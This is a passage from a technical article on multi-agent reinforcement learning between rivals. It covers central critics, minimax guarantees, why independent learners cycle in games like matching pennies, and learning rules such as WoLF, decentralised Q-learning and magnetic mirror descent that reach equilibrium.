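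But Lowe and colleagues give a different reason for using a central critic, which applies to opponents too. An independent learner's environment changes as the other agents learn. If the learner conditions on everyone's actions, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and those actions, however the policies change. In matching pennies, a local critic has to revise its value for heads every time the mismatcher's bias shifts, while the central critic's four values, one for each pair of actions, stay the same. Sharma and colleagues also cite this benefit. It is only partial in longer games, because an action's value includes later rewards, which still depend on the changing policies.

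A version of the credit assignment problem also arises between opponents. A poker player who wins a hand may have bet well or may just have faced a weak hand. A critic that sees both hands can distinguish these cases better than one that sees only the player's own cards, and experiments in simulation suggest that this can make learning less noisy. A central critic can therefore be useful between opponents. It loses the benefits that depend on shared goals, but it still gives steadier estimates to anyone who has the data. Even in teams, a central critic is not always needed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that independent learners can be surprisingly strong baselines, especially when the agents share parameters and have similar roles.

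### Securing the value of the game

The last claim applies only to two-player zero-sum games and has the most mathematical support. In matching pennies, a matcher who flips a fair coin is guaranteed an average payoff of 0 without knowing anything about its rival, and a minimax policy gives the same kind of guarantee in any two-player zero-sum Markov game.

To find that policy, a player still has to know the payoffs. Suppose matching on heads pays the matcher 2 instead of 1, and everything else stays the same. If the matcher shows heads with probability x, it expects 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 against heads and (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x against tails. The two are equal at x = 0.4, which guarantees the matcher 0.2 a round on average. A fair coin guarantees only 0, because a mismatcher who always shows tails can keep the matcher's average at 0. A matcher who doesn't know about the larger payoff can't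 work out that it should show heads 40% of the time.

A learner can earn at least the value of the game without ever finding the policy that guarantees it. Against a mismatcher who always shows tails, the matcher will never see two heads and so never discover the prize. But it will soon learn that tails wins every time, and by always showing tails it earns 1 a round, far more than the game's value of 0.2.

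Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that, in zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps, a learner can secure close to the minimax value on average over many games without seeing its opponent's actions. The learner sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. At each state it keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward to come, and it makes actions more likely if they have done well there. Its shortfall in each game is the minimax value minus its expected payoff. Over K games, the total shortfall is at most of order K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average per game shrinks towards zero. The bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has, even though a learner who cannot see those actions cannot learn the rules by which the state changes.

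*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improved the bound on the total shortfall to order √K. No method can guarantee slower growth in K. Over a million games, the average shortfall falls by a factor of about 100 under the older bound and about 1,000 under the newer one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result holds even if the opponent knows the game and the learner's algorithm, and chooses its policy for each game after seeing the learner's.

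The newer method is not yet practical because it keeps a weight on each of up to (HK + 1)^S guesses about future losses, where K is the number of games, H is the number of steps in each game and S is the number of states. For 1,000 games of five steps with ten states in all, that is up to about 10³⁷ guesses. Liu and colleagues leave an efficient version as an open problem. The method of Tian and colleagues learns more slowly but is efficient to run.

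Tian and colleagues show that a learner cannot count on getting more than the minimax value, even when the opponent is weak enough to allow it. In the worst case, the number of games it needs to match the best fixed policy against the opponents it faced grows exponentially with the length of each game. In their example, only one sequence of choices is rewarded, as with a combination lock, and the opponent scrambles the states along the way so that the learner gets no useful feedback until the end. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations to try. The guarantees therefore use the minimax value as their benchmark.

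These results support the claim that a player can do without its rival's data, but they cover only the learner's average winnings while it keeps adapting. They do not guarantee that its policy at any given moment is close to minimax, so if its owner stops the learning and releases the latest policy, a new opponent may be able to exploit it.

### Where the argument is strong, and where it is weak

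Tian and colleagues distinguish two settings for multi-agent learning. In the offline setting, a designer controls all the players, usually in a simulator, and wants to find a good policy in as few games as possible. In the online setting, the designer controls only one player and the result of every game matters, which suits an agent that learns throughout its lifetime.

The argument for training apart is strongest in the online setting, when the players have different owners. Amato (2024) notes in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that decentralised training is required when agents cannot coordinate beforehand. Rivals are in that position more often than teammates, since even rivals who could arrange joint training have reasons to avoid it. Daskalakis and colleagues note that independent learners can operate without knowing how many other agents there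 are or whether they are friendly. An agent released into an open market may never find out either of these things.

Several real settings fit this description:

- **Markets.** Bidders in repeated advertising auctions choose their bids separately and compete for the same slots. Traders in financial markets can observe only part of what others do and how they move prices. *MARLEM*, which simulates local energy markets, describes decentralised training as the closest match to the constraints of many real systems, and notes that it has no single point of failure.
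- **Security and cyber defence.** A defender does not receive the attacker's observations or training data, and may see only some of the attacker's actions.
- **Wireless networks.** Transmitters that share a band decide at the same moment, without knowing what the others are about to do.
- **Driving.** Cars from different makers share the road and have to respond to one another, but cannot realistically stream all their sensor data to each other in real time.

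Liu and colleagues cite driving, auctions, wireless networks and security as reasons to study learners who cannot see their opponents' actions. Driving shows that learners can face this information barrier without having a security guarantee. Two drivers approaching a junction both lose if they crash, so their game is not zero-sum, and neither can secure a good outcome alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* warns that agents trained apart may settle into selfish or conflicting behaviour unless their rewards encourage cooperation.

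Much of the experimental work on such settings takes place in simulators, where the argument for training rivals apart is weakest. One developer owns all the agents, so nobody needs to withhold data or lie about it. Overfitting to known opponents remains a problem, but the developer can treat it by varying the opponents. The guarantee that a learner can do without its rival's data is no reason to discard that data. A developer may still prefer local critics because they are simpler, or because the agents must keep learning alone after release, and can test these reasons by training with local critics and with centralised ones.

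### Sharing within a team only

Many contests are between teams, where the arguments for sharing apply to teammates and the arguments against it apply to opponents. Teammates have the same goal, so they can gain from coordination and have no motive to mislead each other. If one organisation owns the whole team, it can also pool the team's data. The natural compromise is to centralise training only within each team.

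Teammates without a central computer can still share some information. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) develops versions of MADDPG for cooperative, adversarial and mixed games. Agents keep their rewards private and, in some versions, pass critic parameters to one another over a communication network during training. If the network links only allies, the team gets some of the benefit of pooled experience without sharing anything with its opponents.

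In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues tested how much sharing within a team helps. They trained defenders for CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated computer network that five agents protect against an intruder. The defenders share a reward, which falls whenever the intruder disrupts ordinary users' work. Each defender sees its own part of the network and can send the others eight-bit messages. They compared independent PPO with MAPPO, a version in which a single central critic sees information from all the defenders.

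MAPPO learned faster at first, but independent PPO finished slightly ahead on average over five runs. Rigoni and colleagues also tried three kinds of message between defenders, which announced the sender's next action, reported how many suspicious processes and events it had found, or flagged malicious activity. The richer messages helped early in training but brought no lasting gain, and the simple flag made results worse. Sharing the reward mattered far more than messages. When each defender was rewarded only for its own part of the network, the team learned more slowly and did much worse.

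The experiment provides little evidence about defence against an intruder who learns, because the attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 follows fixed rules. The trained defenders also performed worse than the best entries in the challenge, and Rigoni and colleagues judge their policies unready for real networks. Better defenders might make more use of a central critic or of messages.

Sharing within a team also depends on its members staying loyal. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the deceptive agent replaced a trusted member, and the others kept believing its messages until they had trained against it. An intruder who took over a network defender could deceive the other defenders in the same way. A team that relies on messages therefore needs to train with a disloyal member before it faces a real one.

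## Why independent learners can cycle

Independent training is straightforward when only one player learns, because that player faces an ordinary single-agent problem as long as the opponent's policy stays fixed. It becomes harder when both players learn at once.

### A problem that keeps changing

A player's expected rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the opponent's possible actions. When the opponent updates its policy, both averages change, so the player faces a different single-agent problem even though the rules of the game are the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

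A small change in the opponent's policy changes a learner's rewards and transition probabilities only slightly, but it can change the learner's best policy abruptly. In matching pennies, if the mismatcher's bias towards heads falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the matcher's expected payoffs hardly change, but its best response switches from always heads to always tails.

Guarantees for single-agent methods assume a fixed problem, but the problem changes when an opponent is also learning. A Q-learner's value estimates, for example, blend rewards from many past rounds, including rounds against policies the opponent has since dropped. This non-stationarity is not always harmful. In the prisoner's dilemma, informing is the best reply to anything the other suspect does, so the solution stays the same as the other suspect learns. Matching pennies is harder because the best reply changes as the opponent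 learns.

### Circling outwards in matching pennies

Suppose both players adjust their probability of showing heads by gradient steps of size η, at the same moment. The matcher's probability is (1 + p)/2, and the slope of its payoff pq with respect to that probability is 2q. The probability therefore rises by 2ηq, and p, which moves twice as fast, rises by 4ηq. (Adjusting p directly, as in the earlier example, gave a step of ηq, so the only difference is the scale of η.) The mismatcher's payoff is −pq, and the two updates are

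p ← p + 4ηq,  q ← q − 4ηp,

with the old values of p and q on the right-hand sides. The equilibrium is p = q = 0, and the squared distance from it after one step is

(p + 4ηq)² + (q − 4ηp)² = (1 + 16η²)(p² + q²).

The cross terms cancel, so the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + 16η²) at every step, whatever the players' current strategies. At η = 0.05 the factor is √1.04, an increase of about 2%. In the table, the matcher starts by showing heads 60% of the time and the mismatcher 50%.

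| Step | Matcher's bias p | Mismatcher's bias q | Distance from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.040 | 0.204 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.152 | −0.154 | 0.216 | 0.153 |
| 8 | −0.002 | −0.234 | 0.234 | 0.118 |
| 16 | −0.274 | 0.005 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| 24 | 0.008 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.164 |
| 32 | 0.374 | −0.013 | 0.375 | 0.193 |
| 64 | 0.700 | −0.047 | 0.702 | 0.373 |

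The mismatcher responds to the matcher's heads by shifting towards tails. By step 8 the matcher is back to playing heads about half the time, but the mismatcher now strongly favours tails, so the matcher shifts towards tails too. The mismatcher then shifts towards heads. A full cycle takes about 32 steps and leaves the pair 87% further from equilibrium than at its start. At step 86 the update rule would push the mismatcher's probability of heads above 1. If the program limits probabilities to between 0 and 1, the pair continues to cycle near those limits and exploitability never falls below 0.5 again.

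Each step raises the player's payoff against the opponent's current strategy, so in that sense neither player makes a mistake. If the players updated their strategies continuously, they would stay on a circle around the equilibrium. A step of finite size follows the tangent and lands just outside the circle. Smaller steps weaken this outward drift but don't reverse it. At η = 0.005, a lap takes about 314 steps and increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 6%.

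Learners that estimate the value of each action and play the best one do worse. Suppose each player plays the best response to the other's last coin. From heads against heads, the mismatcher switches to tails, then the matcher does, then the mismatcher returns to heads and the matcher follows, completing a cycle of four rounds. Both players are fully predictable, so exploitability is 1 at every round. Better value estimates would not help, because heads and tails have equal value at equilibrium, and a player cannot work out from equal values that it should play each half the time.

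### What a central critic leaves unsolved

Every step in the table uses the opponent's exact bias, so the updates are already free of the noise that a central critic would remove. The critic's value for each pair of coins stays fixed as the players learn, but to improve its policy the matcher still has to average these values over the mismatcher's current probabilities of showing heads and tails. The average is q for heads and −q for tails, which gives the same step as before, so the players still circle outwards.

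The same structure appears in larger systems with central critics, such as MADDPG. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) describes how, in a two-player contest, one MADDPG policy climbs the gradient of the shared objective while the other simultaneously descends it. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the rotation as a problem for MADDPG and for MATD3, another method with central critics. It changes how the networks take their gradient steps but not what information the critics can access, then measures how far the policies end up from equilibrium in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

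### Averaging over time

Although the players in the table never settle, their time-averaged policies are close to equilibrium. Over the first 32 steps, p averages 0.002 and q averages 0.027. Playing these averages would give an exploitability of about 0.015, compared with 0.193 for the policies the players had reached. On each lap, a player is biased towards tails as much as towards heads, so the biases mostly cancel in the average.

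This holds far beyond matching pennies, and the reason is short enough to give in full. A player's regret after T rounds is what the best single fixed policy would have earned it against the opponent's actual play, minus what the player did earn. Write μₜ and νₜ for the policies in round t:

R₁ = max over μ of Σ U(μ, νₜ) − Σ U(μₜ, νₜ),
R₂ = Σ U(μₜ, νₜ) − min over ν of Σ U(μₜ, ν).

Add the two and the actual winnings cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a one-shot game the payoff is also linear in each player's probabilities, so playing μ against each νₜ in turn earns the same total as playing it T times against the average policy ν̄. What remains is

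exploitability(μ̄, ν̄) = (R₁ + R₂) / 2T.

A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret shrinks to zero. If both players are no-regret learners, their average policies must approach equilibrium, even if their current policies keep swinging. Gradient steps are no-regret if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Each player can run such a rule and track its own average policy without any information from the other. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) plotted the paths of several policy-gradient variants in matching pennies and other small games that cause cycles, and the average policy converged in every game tested.

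Averages are awkward to use outside small games because the linearity in the proof fails once a game has several steps. Suppose a player must go left in two successive rooms to win 1, and going right in the first room ends the game with nothing. One policy always goes left and wins every time, and another always goes right and never wins. Tossing a coin before each game to choose between them wins half the time. Averaging their probabilities in each room gives a policy that goes left half the time in each and wins only a quarter of its games.

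In games that never return to the same situation, the average can be repaired by weighting each policy in a given room by how often its own choices lead there. Only the first policy reaches the second room, so the corrected average always goes left there and wins half its games. General Markov games can revisit states, and Daskalakis and colleagues point out that rewriting one as a tree of distinct situations makes its size grow exponentially with the game's length. They also warn that averaging can fail altogether for policy gradient learners in such games, because the proofs behind it require a convexity that the games lack.

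Averaging policies is harder in practice with neural networks. A network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights of a thousand snapshots does not produce the average of their policies. A developer could store all the snapshots and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture, which adds errors. Fiegel and colleagues cite this difficulty as part of the reason for the recent interest in last-iterate convergence, where the policies being played, rather than their average, approach the equilibrium.

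Rivals who learn by playing each other have a further reason to want the last iterate to converge, because each faces the other's current policy, not its average. At step 64 of the table, the matcher shows heads 85% of the time, so a new opponent who played it at that point could win 0.7 a round on average. Guaranteeing last-iterate convergence takes a different learning rule, and usually more games.

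### What no uncoupled rule can do

A large class of learning rules, not just gradient steps, can fail to reach equilibrium when games are not zero-sum. A rule is uncoupled if it takes no account of the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule that moves each player's policy smoothly in continuous time reaches the Nash equilibrium in every such game, even among those that have only one.

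Their proof with finitely many actions uses a three-player game devised by James Jordan. The players stand in a circle, each shows heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the next player. Player i earns 1 for showing tails against heads, aᵢ for showing heads against tails, and nothing if the coins agree. Everyone must randomise at equilibrium, since three players in a circle cannot all differ from the next. A player will randomise only if heads and tails give the same expected payoff, which requires the next player to show heads with probability aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ). If every aᵢ is 1, everyone shows heads half the time. If a₃ rises to 1.5, player 1 has to show heads 60% of the time, although player 1's own payoffs have not changed.

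Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, restate the rest of the argument as follows. If all prizes start at 1 and only player 3's varies, the equilibrium moves along a line on which players 2 and 3 flip fair coins and player 1 shows heads with probability x, for any x near one half. Every point on that line is the equilibrium of some game, so a rule that always converges must come to rest there. But player 1's payoffs are the same in all those games, so an uncoupled player 1 must behave identically in them. So in the original game, when the other two are at one half, player 1 stays wherever it is near one half. If a small disturbance moves player 1 off equilibrium, its own rule does not move it back. The same is true of players 2 and 3.

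A stable equilibrium needs something to pull players back after a disturbance. Hart and Mas-Colell show that near the equilibrium player 1's speed of adjustment depends only on player 2's displacement, player 2's only on player 3's, and player 3's only on player 1's. Call the three coefficients c, d and e. The growth rates of small disturbances are the system's eigenvalues, which are the three cube roots of cde. Unless cde is zero, the roots are evenly spaced on a circle around zero in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part and some disturbance grows. If cde is zero, all three growth rates are zero and no disturbance dies away at the steady rate the theorem requires.

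The proof assumes nothing about the players' wish to win. It also gives them more than a DTDE learner would get, since each sees the others' exact probabilities. What it does assume is that the rule is smooth, has no randomness of its own and keeps no memory beyond the current policies. Relaxing these conditions helps:

- Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, turned to random rules for repeated play. Rules that react only to the current round cannot guarantee reaching an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, even where one exists, but recalling two rounds is enough. Rules with a finite memory and random experiments can bring play close to an equilibrium in every finite game.
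- *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives the players some internal state, so that they can anticipate where play is heading. One such rule can reach the equilibrium of a four-player game, but it fails in a second game with the same payoff tables and the same equilibrium, in which the players face different opponents.

Foster and Young's regret testing, which tries new policies at random, escapes in the same way but never settles permanently. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule can need a number of rounds exponential in n to reach even an approximate Nash equilibrium.

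Lack of information is not always the only obstacle to convergence. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) exhibits games in which no dynamic, in continuous or discrete time, converges to Nash equilibrium, whatever the players know. By contrast, each of Hart and Mas-Colell's games has a single equilibrium, and a rule given all the payoffs could move straight to it.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not cover two-player zero-sum games because its proof needs a payoff that one player cannot see, and in these games each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do converge in these games and in a few other special families. This exception does not extend to all zero-sum games with more players. Jordan's three-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a fourth player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the others',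 but the original three have as much trouble converging as before. Even with two players, some uncoupled rules fail to converge, such as simultaneous gradient steps in matching pennies.

### Cycles in games with no bluffing

Independent learners can cycle even when neither player needs to randomise. Anne Condon showed this in 1990 with a kind of zero-sum Markov game called a simple stochastic game. Srivathsan's *Simple Stochastic Games* describes a token that moves over a network of points with two exits each. At some points one player, Max, picks the exit, at others the opponent, Min, does, and at the rest a fair coin decides. Max tries to bring the token to a particular end point and Min tries to prevent it. Both players see everything and move one at a time, and each has an optimal policy that picks one fixed exit at every point. *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (2018)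 treats Pig, a dice game in which players choose between rolling again and banking their points, as a game of this type.

As Daskalakis and colleagues recount, Condon found that natural ways of learning independently can cycle forever, even when each player knows the exact value of every move against the opponent's current policy. This can happen when both players run policy iteration, in which a player works out the value of each position and then switches to a better move wherever there is one. It can also happen when each player computes a full best response to the other's last policy.

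In a variation on matching pennies, players can miss a simple equilibrium in this way. Each player may also pass. If both pass, nobody wins anything, and if only one passes, that player wins half a point from the other. Both passing is an equilibrium, since showing a coin to someone who passes loses half a point. But two players who start by showing coins and always play the best reply to the other's last move will never pass, because showing the right side of the coin wins a whole point, so they repeat the same four-round cycle as before.

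Condon also showed that play converges if one player uses policy iteration while the other computes a complete best response each time. Srivathsan's notes prove this for a version in which Max changes one exit at a time. When Max switches to a better exit and Min then re-optimises completely, Max's chance of winning from that point strictly rises, and it doesn't fall from any other point. Max therefore never repeats a policy, and since there are only finitely many, the process ends at an equilibrium. When both players switch at once, Max chooses its switch as an improvement against Min's old policy, which Min is changing at the same time. Max's chances of winning can then fall, so the players can return to an earlier pair of policies.

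The same contrast appears when players move simultaneously. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, trace the two-sided method to Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969). It solves a small one-shot game at each state and updates both policies together. Van der Wal found in 1978 that it does not converge in general. Hoffman and Karp's one-sided method, from 1966, does converge, but each iteration solves a full single-agent problem for one player. The number of these problems can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and this ratio is 100 when γ = 0.99. All these methods assume that the rules of the game are known, so noise and missing data do not explain the failures.

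## Learning rules that reach equilibrium without shared information

The cycles come from how players update their policies, so players can stop them by updating differently, without exchanging data. A player can vary how fast it learns, update some of its estimates more slowly, or add a penalty that pulls its policy towards a reference policy. Unless stated otherwise, the guarantees below cover only two-player zero-sum games.

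### Learning at different speeds

In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2001), Bowling and Veloso set two goals for a learner. A learner is rational if, whenever the other players' policies settle, its own policy settles on a best response to them. It is convergent if its policy also settles when the others are learning, which usually means learning by the same rule.

Each goal is easy to meet on its own. A matcher who always flips a fair coin is convergent but never profits from an opponent who always shows heads. A matcher who plays the best response to the opponent's last coin profits from that opponent, but falls into the four-round cycle if the opponent uses the same rule. If both players meet both goals, their policies settle and each is a best response to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium. Neither goal applies when the opponent keeps adapting by some other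 rule.

Bowling and Veloso's algorithm follows the principle "win or learn fast" (WoLF). Each player updates its policy in small steps while winning and larger ones while losing. A player is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent than its equilibrium policy would. Since a player doesn't know its equilibrium policy, the practical version uses the average of the player's past policies instead.

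In matching pennies, let p and q be the matcher's and mismatcher's biases towards heads, with 0 meaning a fair coin. A fair coin earns 0 on average, so the matcher is winning when pq is positive and the mismatcher is winning when pq is negative. Suppose p = 0.2 and q = 0. The mismatcher starts to favour tails, so the matcher is now losing and moves quickly back towards a fair coin, while the mismatcher moves slowly because it is winning. If the winner's step size w and the loser's step size l are both very small, wp² + lq² stays constant until p reaches 0. At that point the mismatcher's bias is √(w/l) times the matcher's starting bias. The players then swap roles, and the bias shrinks by the same factor in each quarter of the cycle. If the loser's steps are twice as large as the winner's, a full cycle leaves the players at a quarter of their original distance from equilibrium.

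The 2001 paper proved that the algorithm is rational but tested its convergence only by simulation. In the longer *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), Bowling and Veloso proved convergence in self-play for a restricted class of repeated one-shot games, but they again relied on simulations for Markov games.

Daskalakis and colleagues obtained a proof for Markov games by keeping the difference between the players' learning speeds fixed. Both players run REINFORCE. To reach accuracy ε, the slow player's step size is of order ε^10.5 and the fast player's ε^6. Both also occasionally choose random actions, because the gradient estimate for an action a player almost never takes has very high variance.

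The fast player can nearly reach a best response before the slow player's policy changes much, so the slow player in effect improves its policy against a worst-case opponent. This resembles the one-sided scheme that Condon proved converges.

The expected reward in a Markov game is not a convex function of the policy, so a gradient method could in principle stop at a poor policy. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that in this setting, a player whose policy can barely be improved by following the gradient is already close to a best response. How close depends on a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play visits each state when one side best-responds with how often the game starts there. If such play reaches a state where the game never starts, the coefficient can be infinite, and there is then no guarantee.

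When the coefficient is finite, the number of games needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the coefficient, the size of the game and its expected length. Over that many games, the slow player's policies on average come within ε of the minimax value against a worst-case opponent. A policy chosen from them at random is therefore nearly safe in expectation, though the latest policy might still be bad.

The theorem gives no guarantee for the fast player. In matching pennies, suppose the mismatcher's steps are 10,000 times the matcher's. Once the matcher gets near a fair coin, its bias stays within about 0.01 of zero, but the mismatcher's bias keeps swinging between −1 and 1. A developer who wants good policies for both sides can run the procedure twice, swapping the roles the second time. Rivals would find it harder to agree on roles, since both would prefer the slow one, which has the guarantee.

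The step sizes in the theorem are also far too small for practical use. At ε = 0.1, they are about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. With a gradient of about 1, the slow player would need around three billion games to change a probability by 0.1. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents and expect that others can improve them.

### Fast and slow estimates

Players can avoid assigning roles if each one separates the speeds of its own estimates. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, give each player two sets of estimates: Q(s, a), the worth of each of its own actions in each state, and V(s), the worth of the state itself. In every round, a player does the following:

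1. It chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The temperature τ controls how random the choice is.
2. It observes its reward r and the next state s′, and moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). It divides the step size by the probability of the action it took, up to a maximum step of 1, so that rarely played actions learn as fast on average as common ones.
3. It moves V(s) towards the average of Q(s, a) under its current policy, with a smaller step size.

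The third step is slow because a player who can't see the opponent's actions can't tell whether an action's value has changed because the opponent changed its policy or because later states changed in value. If V barely changes, then changes in Q mostly reflect the opponent's policy. At each state, the players are in effect repeating a one-shot game with almost constant payoffs, and randomised replies of this kind lead to near-equilibrium play in zero-sum games. The value estimates then slowly adjust to this play. Shapley's update, which replaces each state's value with the minimax value of its one-shot game, shrinks the distance between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times what it was, so the estimates converge.

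The players keep separate value estimates, which need not be exact opposites, so the one-shot games they perceive may not be exactly zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues prove that this discrepancy vanishes. If the temperature falls to zero, both players' value estimates converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1, and a weighted average of their past policies converges to an equilibrium. If the temperature stops at a positive level, the remaining error is at most proportional to that level. The learner is also rational, meaning that against an opponent whose policy settles while still giving every action some probability, its value estimates approach what a best response would earn.

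These convergence results are asymptotic and give no rate, so convergence may be very slow. In the simulations, which used five states and three actions per player, the step size after c visits to a state was c^(−0.9) for Q and 1/c for V. After a million visits, the step for Q is only four times the step for V. In the version designed for exact convergence, the temperature starts at 0.07 and would still be 0.066 after a million visits. The simulated values came close to equilibrium, but the temperature had hardly changed by then.

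*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) adds an explicit policy to this design. Each player has a fast critic, which learns Q as before, and a slow critic, which learns V. An actor, which updates at a speed between the two, moves the policy a small step towards the action that the fast critic rates highest, with a small exploration rate spread over all the actions. The rule computes no gradients. It makes the policy a running average of the player's past best replies, so the player's own policy does the averaging that dampens cycling.

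The guarantee therefore covers the players' current policies. In the limit, a player who deviates can gain at most twice the exploration rate times the largest expected reward, divided by (1 − γ)². With an exploration rate of 0.002, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.8, the bound is 0.1. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the bound to 40, out of a maximum total discounted reward of 100. A long-horizon game would so need much less exploration to keep the bound small, which makes rarely played actions slower to learn.

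Donmez and colleagues tested the rule on random games with three states and three actions per player. After ten million steps, averaged over ten runs, the possible gain had fallen below the bound of 0.1, and the results were comparable to those of decentralised Q-learning. But the proof requires the slow critic to update more slowly than the actor, and in the simulation it updated faster. At step k, the slow critic's step size was 10/(k + 1) and the actor's was (k + 1)^(−0.95), so the slow critic's was still about 4.5 times as large at the end. With these settings the order would reverse only after about 10²⁰ steps. The experiment shows that the rule can work on small games, but not that it works for the reason given in the proof.

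The same rule also converges, under a somewhat tighter condition on the step sizes, when all the players share one reward, so a player using it doesn't need to know whether the others are partners or rivals. Convergence relies on a strong assumption about the game, that every state has some chance of coming next whatever the current state and the players' actions. Sayin and colleagues use a weaker assumption when the final temperature is positive, requiring only that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

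### Looking one step ahead

Players can also counteract the outward drift by anticipating each other's next move. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure the slope of their payoffs at the trial policies, and then apply that slope to their original policies. In matching pennies with steps of size s, the trial policies are p′ = p + sq and q′ = q − sp, and the full update is

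p ← p + sq′ = (1 − s²)p + sq,  q ← q − sp′ = (1 − s²)q − sp.

At s = 0.2, the look-ahead shrinks each bias by 4% before adding the usual step. The squared distance from equilibrium is then multiplied by 0.96² + 0.2² = 0.9616, so the players spiral in towards it.

Daskalakis and colleagues were interested in this method because both players use the same step size, so it would be strongly independent. They tried it on von Neumann's ratio game, a Markov game with a single state in which each pair of actions has its own reward and its own probability of ending the game. The usual proof of convergence requires that the update never points away from the equilibrium, and they showed that this condition can fail even when each player has only two actions. The method still converged in their examples, though in one case slowly and with oscillations. They left proving convergence as an open problem.

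In 2021, Wei and colleagues proved that optimistic gradient descent-ascent, a relative of this method, converges in Markov games. Sayin and colleagues point out that when players using it have to learn from play, they must coordinate to hold their policies fixed over the same stretches of rounds. Rivals have the same difficulty with extragradient steps, since a player can measure the slope at the trial policies only while its opponent is also playing a trial policy.

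### Shrinking towards a reference policy

A player can also produce the shrinkage directly, using nothing but its own policy. Suppose the matcher maximises pq − p²/8 instead of pq, and the mismatcher maximises −pq − q²/8. The penalty grows as a player moves away from a fair coin. The slope of the matcher's new objective is q − p/4, so a step of size 0.2 gives

p ← 0.95p + 0.2q,  q ← 0.95q − 0.2p.

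This is the same update that spiralled outwards, apart from the 5% shrinkage. The cross terms cancel as before, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.95² + 0.2² = 0.9425. Both versions in the table start from p = 0.2 and q = 0.

| Step | Distance, no penalty | Distance, with penalty | Exploitability, no penalty | Exploitability, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
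| 1 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.234 | 0.158 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| 32 | 0.375 | 0.078 | 0.193 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.702 | 0.030 | 0.373 | 0.021 |

The players' strategies still cycle around the equilibrium, but each cycle is smaller than the last. The update reduces the sum of the squares of the two biases, whereas exploitability depends on their sum, so exploitability rises at the first step and falls later.

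The step size must be small relative to the penalty. If the penalty on the matcher is αp²/2 (α = 0.25 in the example) and the step size is s, the factor is (1 − sα)² + s², which is below 1 only if s is less than 2α/(1 + α²). With no penalty, no step size brings the factor below 1.

### Removing the bias

Matching pennies flatters this method, because the penalty pulls towards a fair coin and a fair coin happens to be the equilibrium. In the variant where matching on heads pays 2, both players should show heads 40% of the time. With the penalty, they settle somewhere else. The matcher's payoff in this game is 0.25 + 0.25p + 0.25q + 1.25pq, and the players stop moving when the slope of each one's payoff exactly balances the pull of its penalty:

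0.25 + 1.25q = αp,  0.25 + 1.25p = −αq.

Solving the two equations gives the policies in the table.

| Penalty α | Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 39.0% | 0.098 |
| 0.25 | 42.3% | 38.5% | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 40.9% | 39.3% | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 40.1% | 39.9% | 0.002 |

Weakening the penalty reduces the bias roughly in proportion. It also slows learning, because a weaker penalty requires smaller steps and also shrinks the error less for a given step size. With a penalty ten times weaker, learning takes about a hundred times as many steps to shrink the error by the same factor. It therefore makes sense to start with a strong penalty and weaken it gradually, which is called annealing.

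The alternative is to keep the penalty strong and change the reference policy. Suppose both players learn with α = 0.25 until they settle at 42.3% and 38.5%, then penalise distance from those policies instead of from a fair coin. They then settle about five times closer to the equilibrium, and exploitability falls from 0.038 to 0.008. Each further change of reference reduces the remaining distance to about a fifth. Each player needs only a copy of its own earlier policy.

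### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general learning rule, magnetic mirror descent. The reference policy ρ is called the magnet. At each update, a player chooses the policy π that maximises

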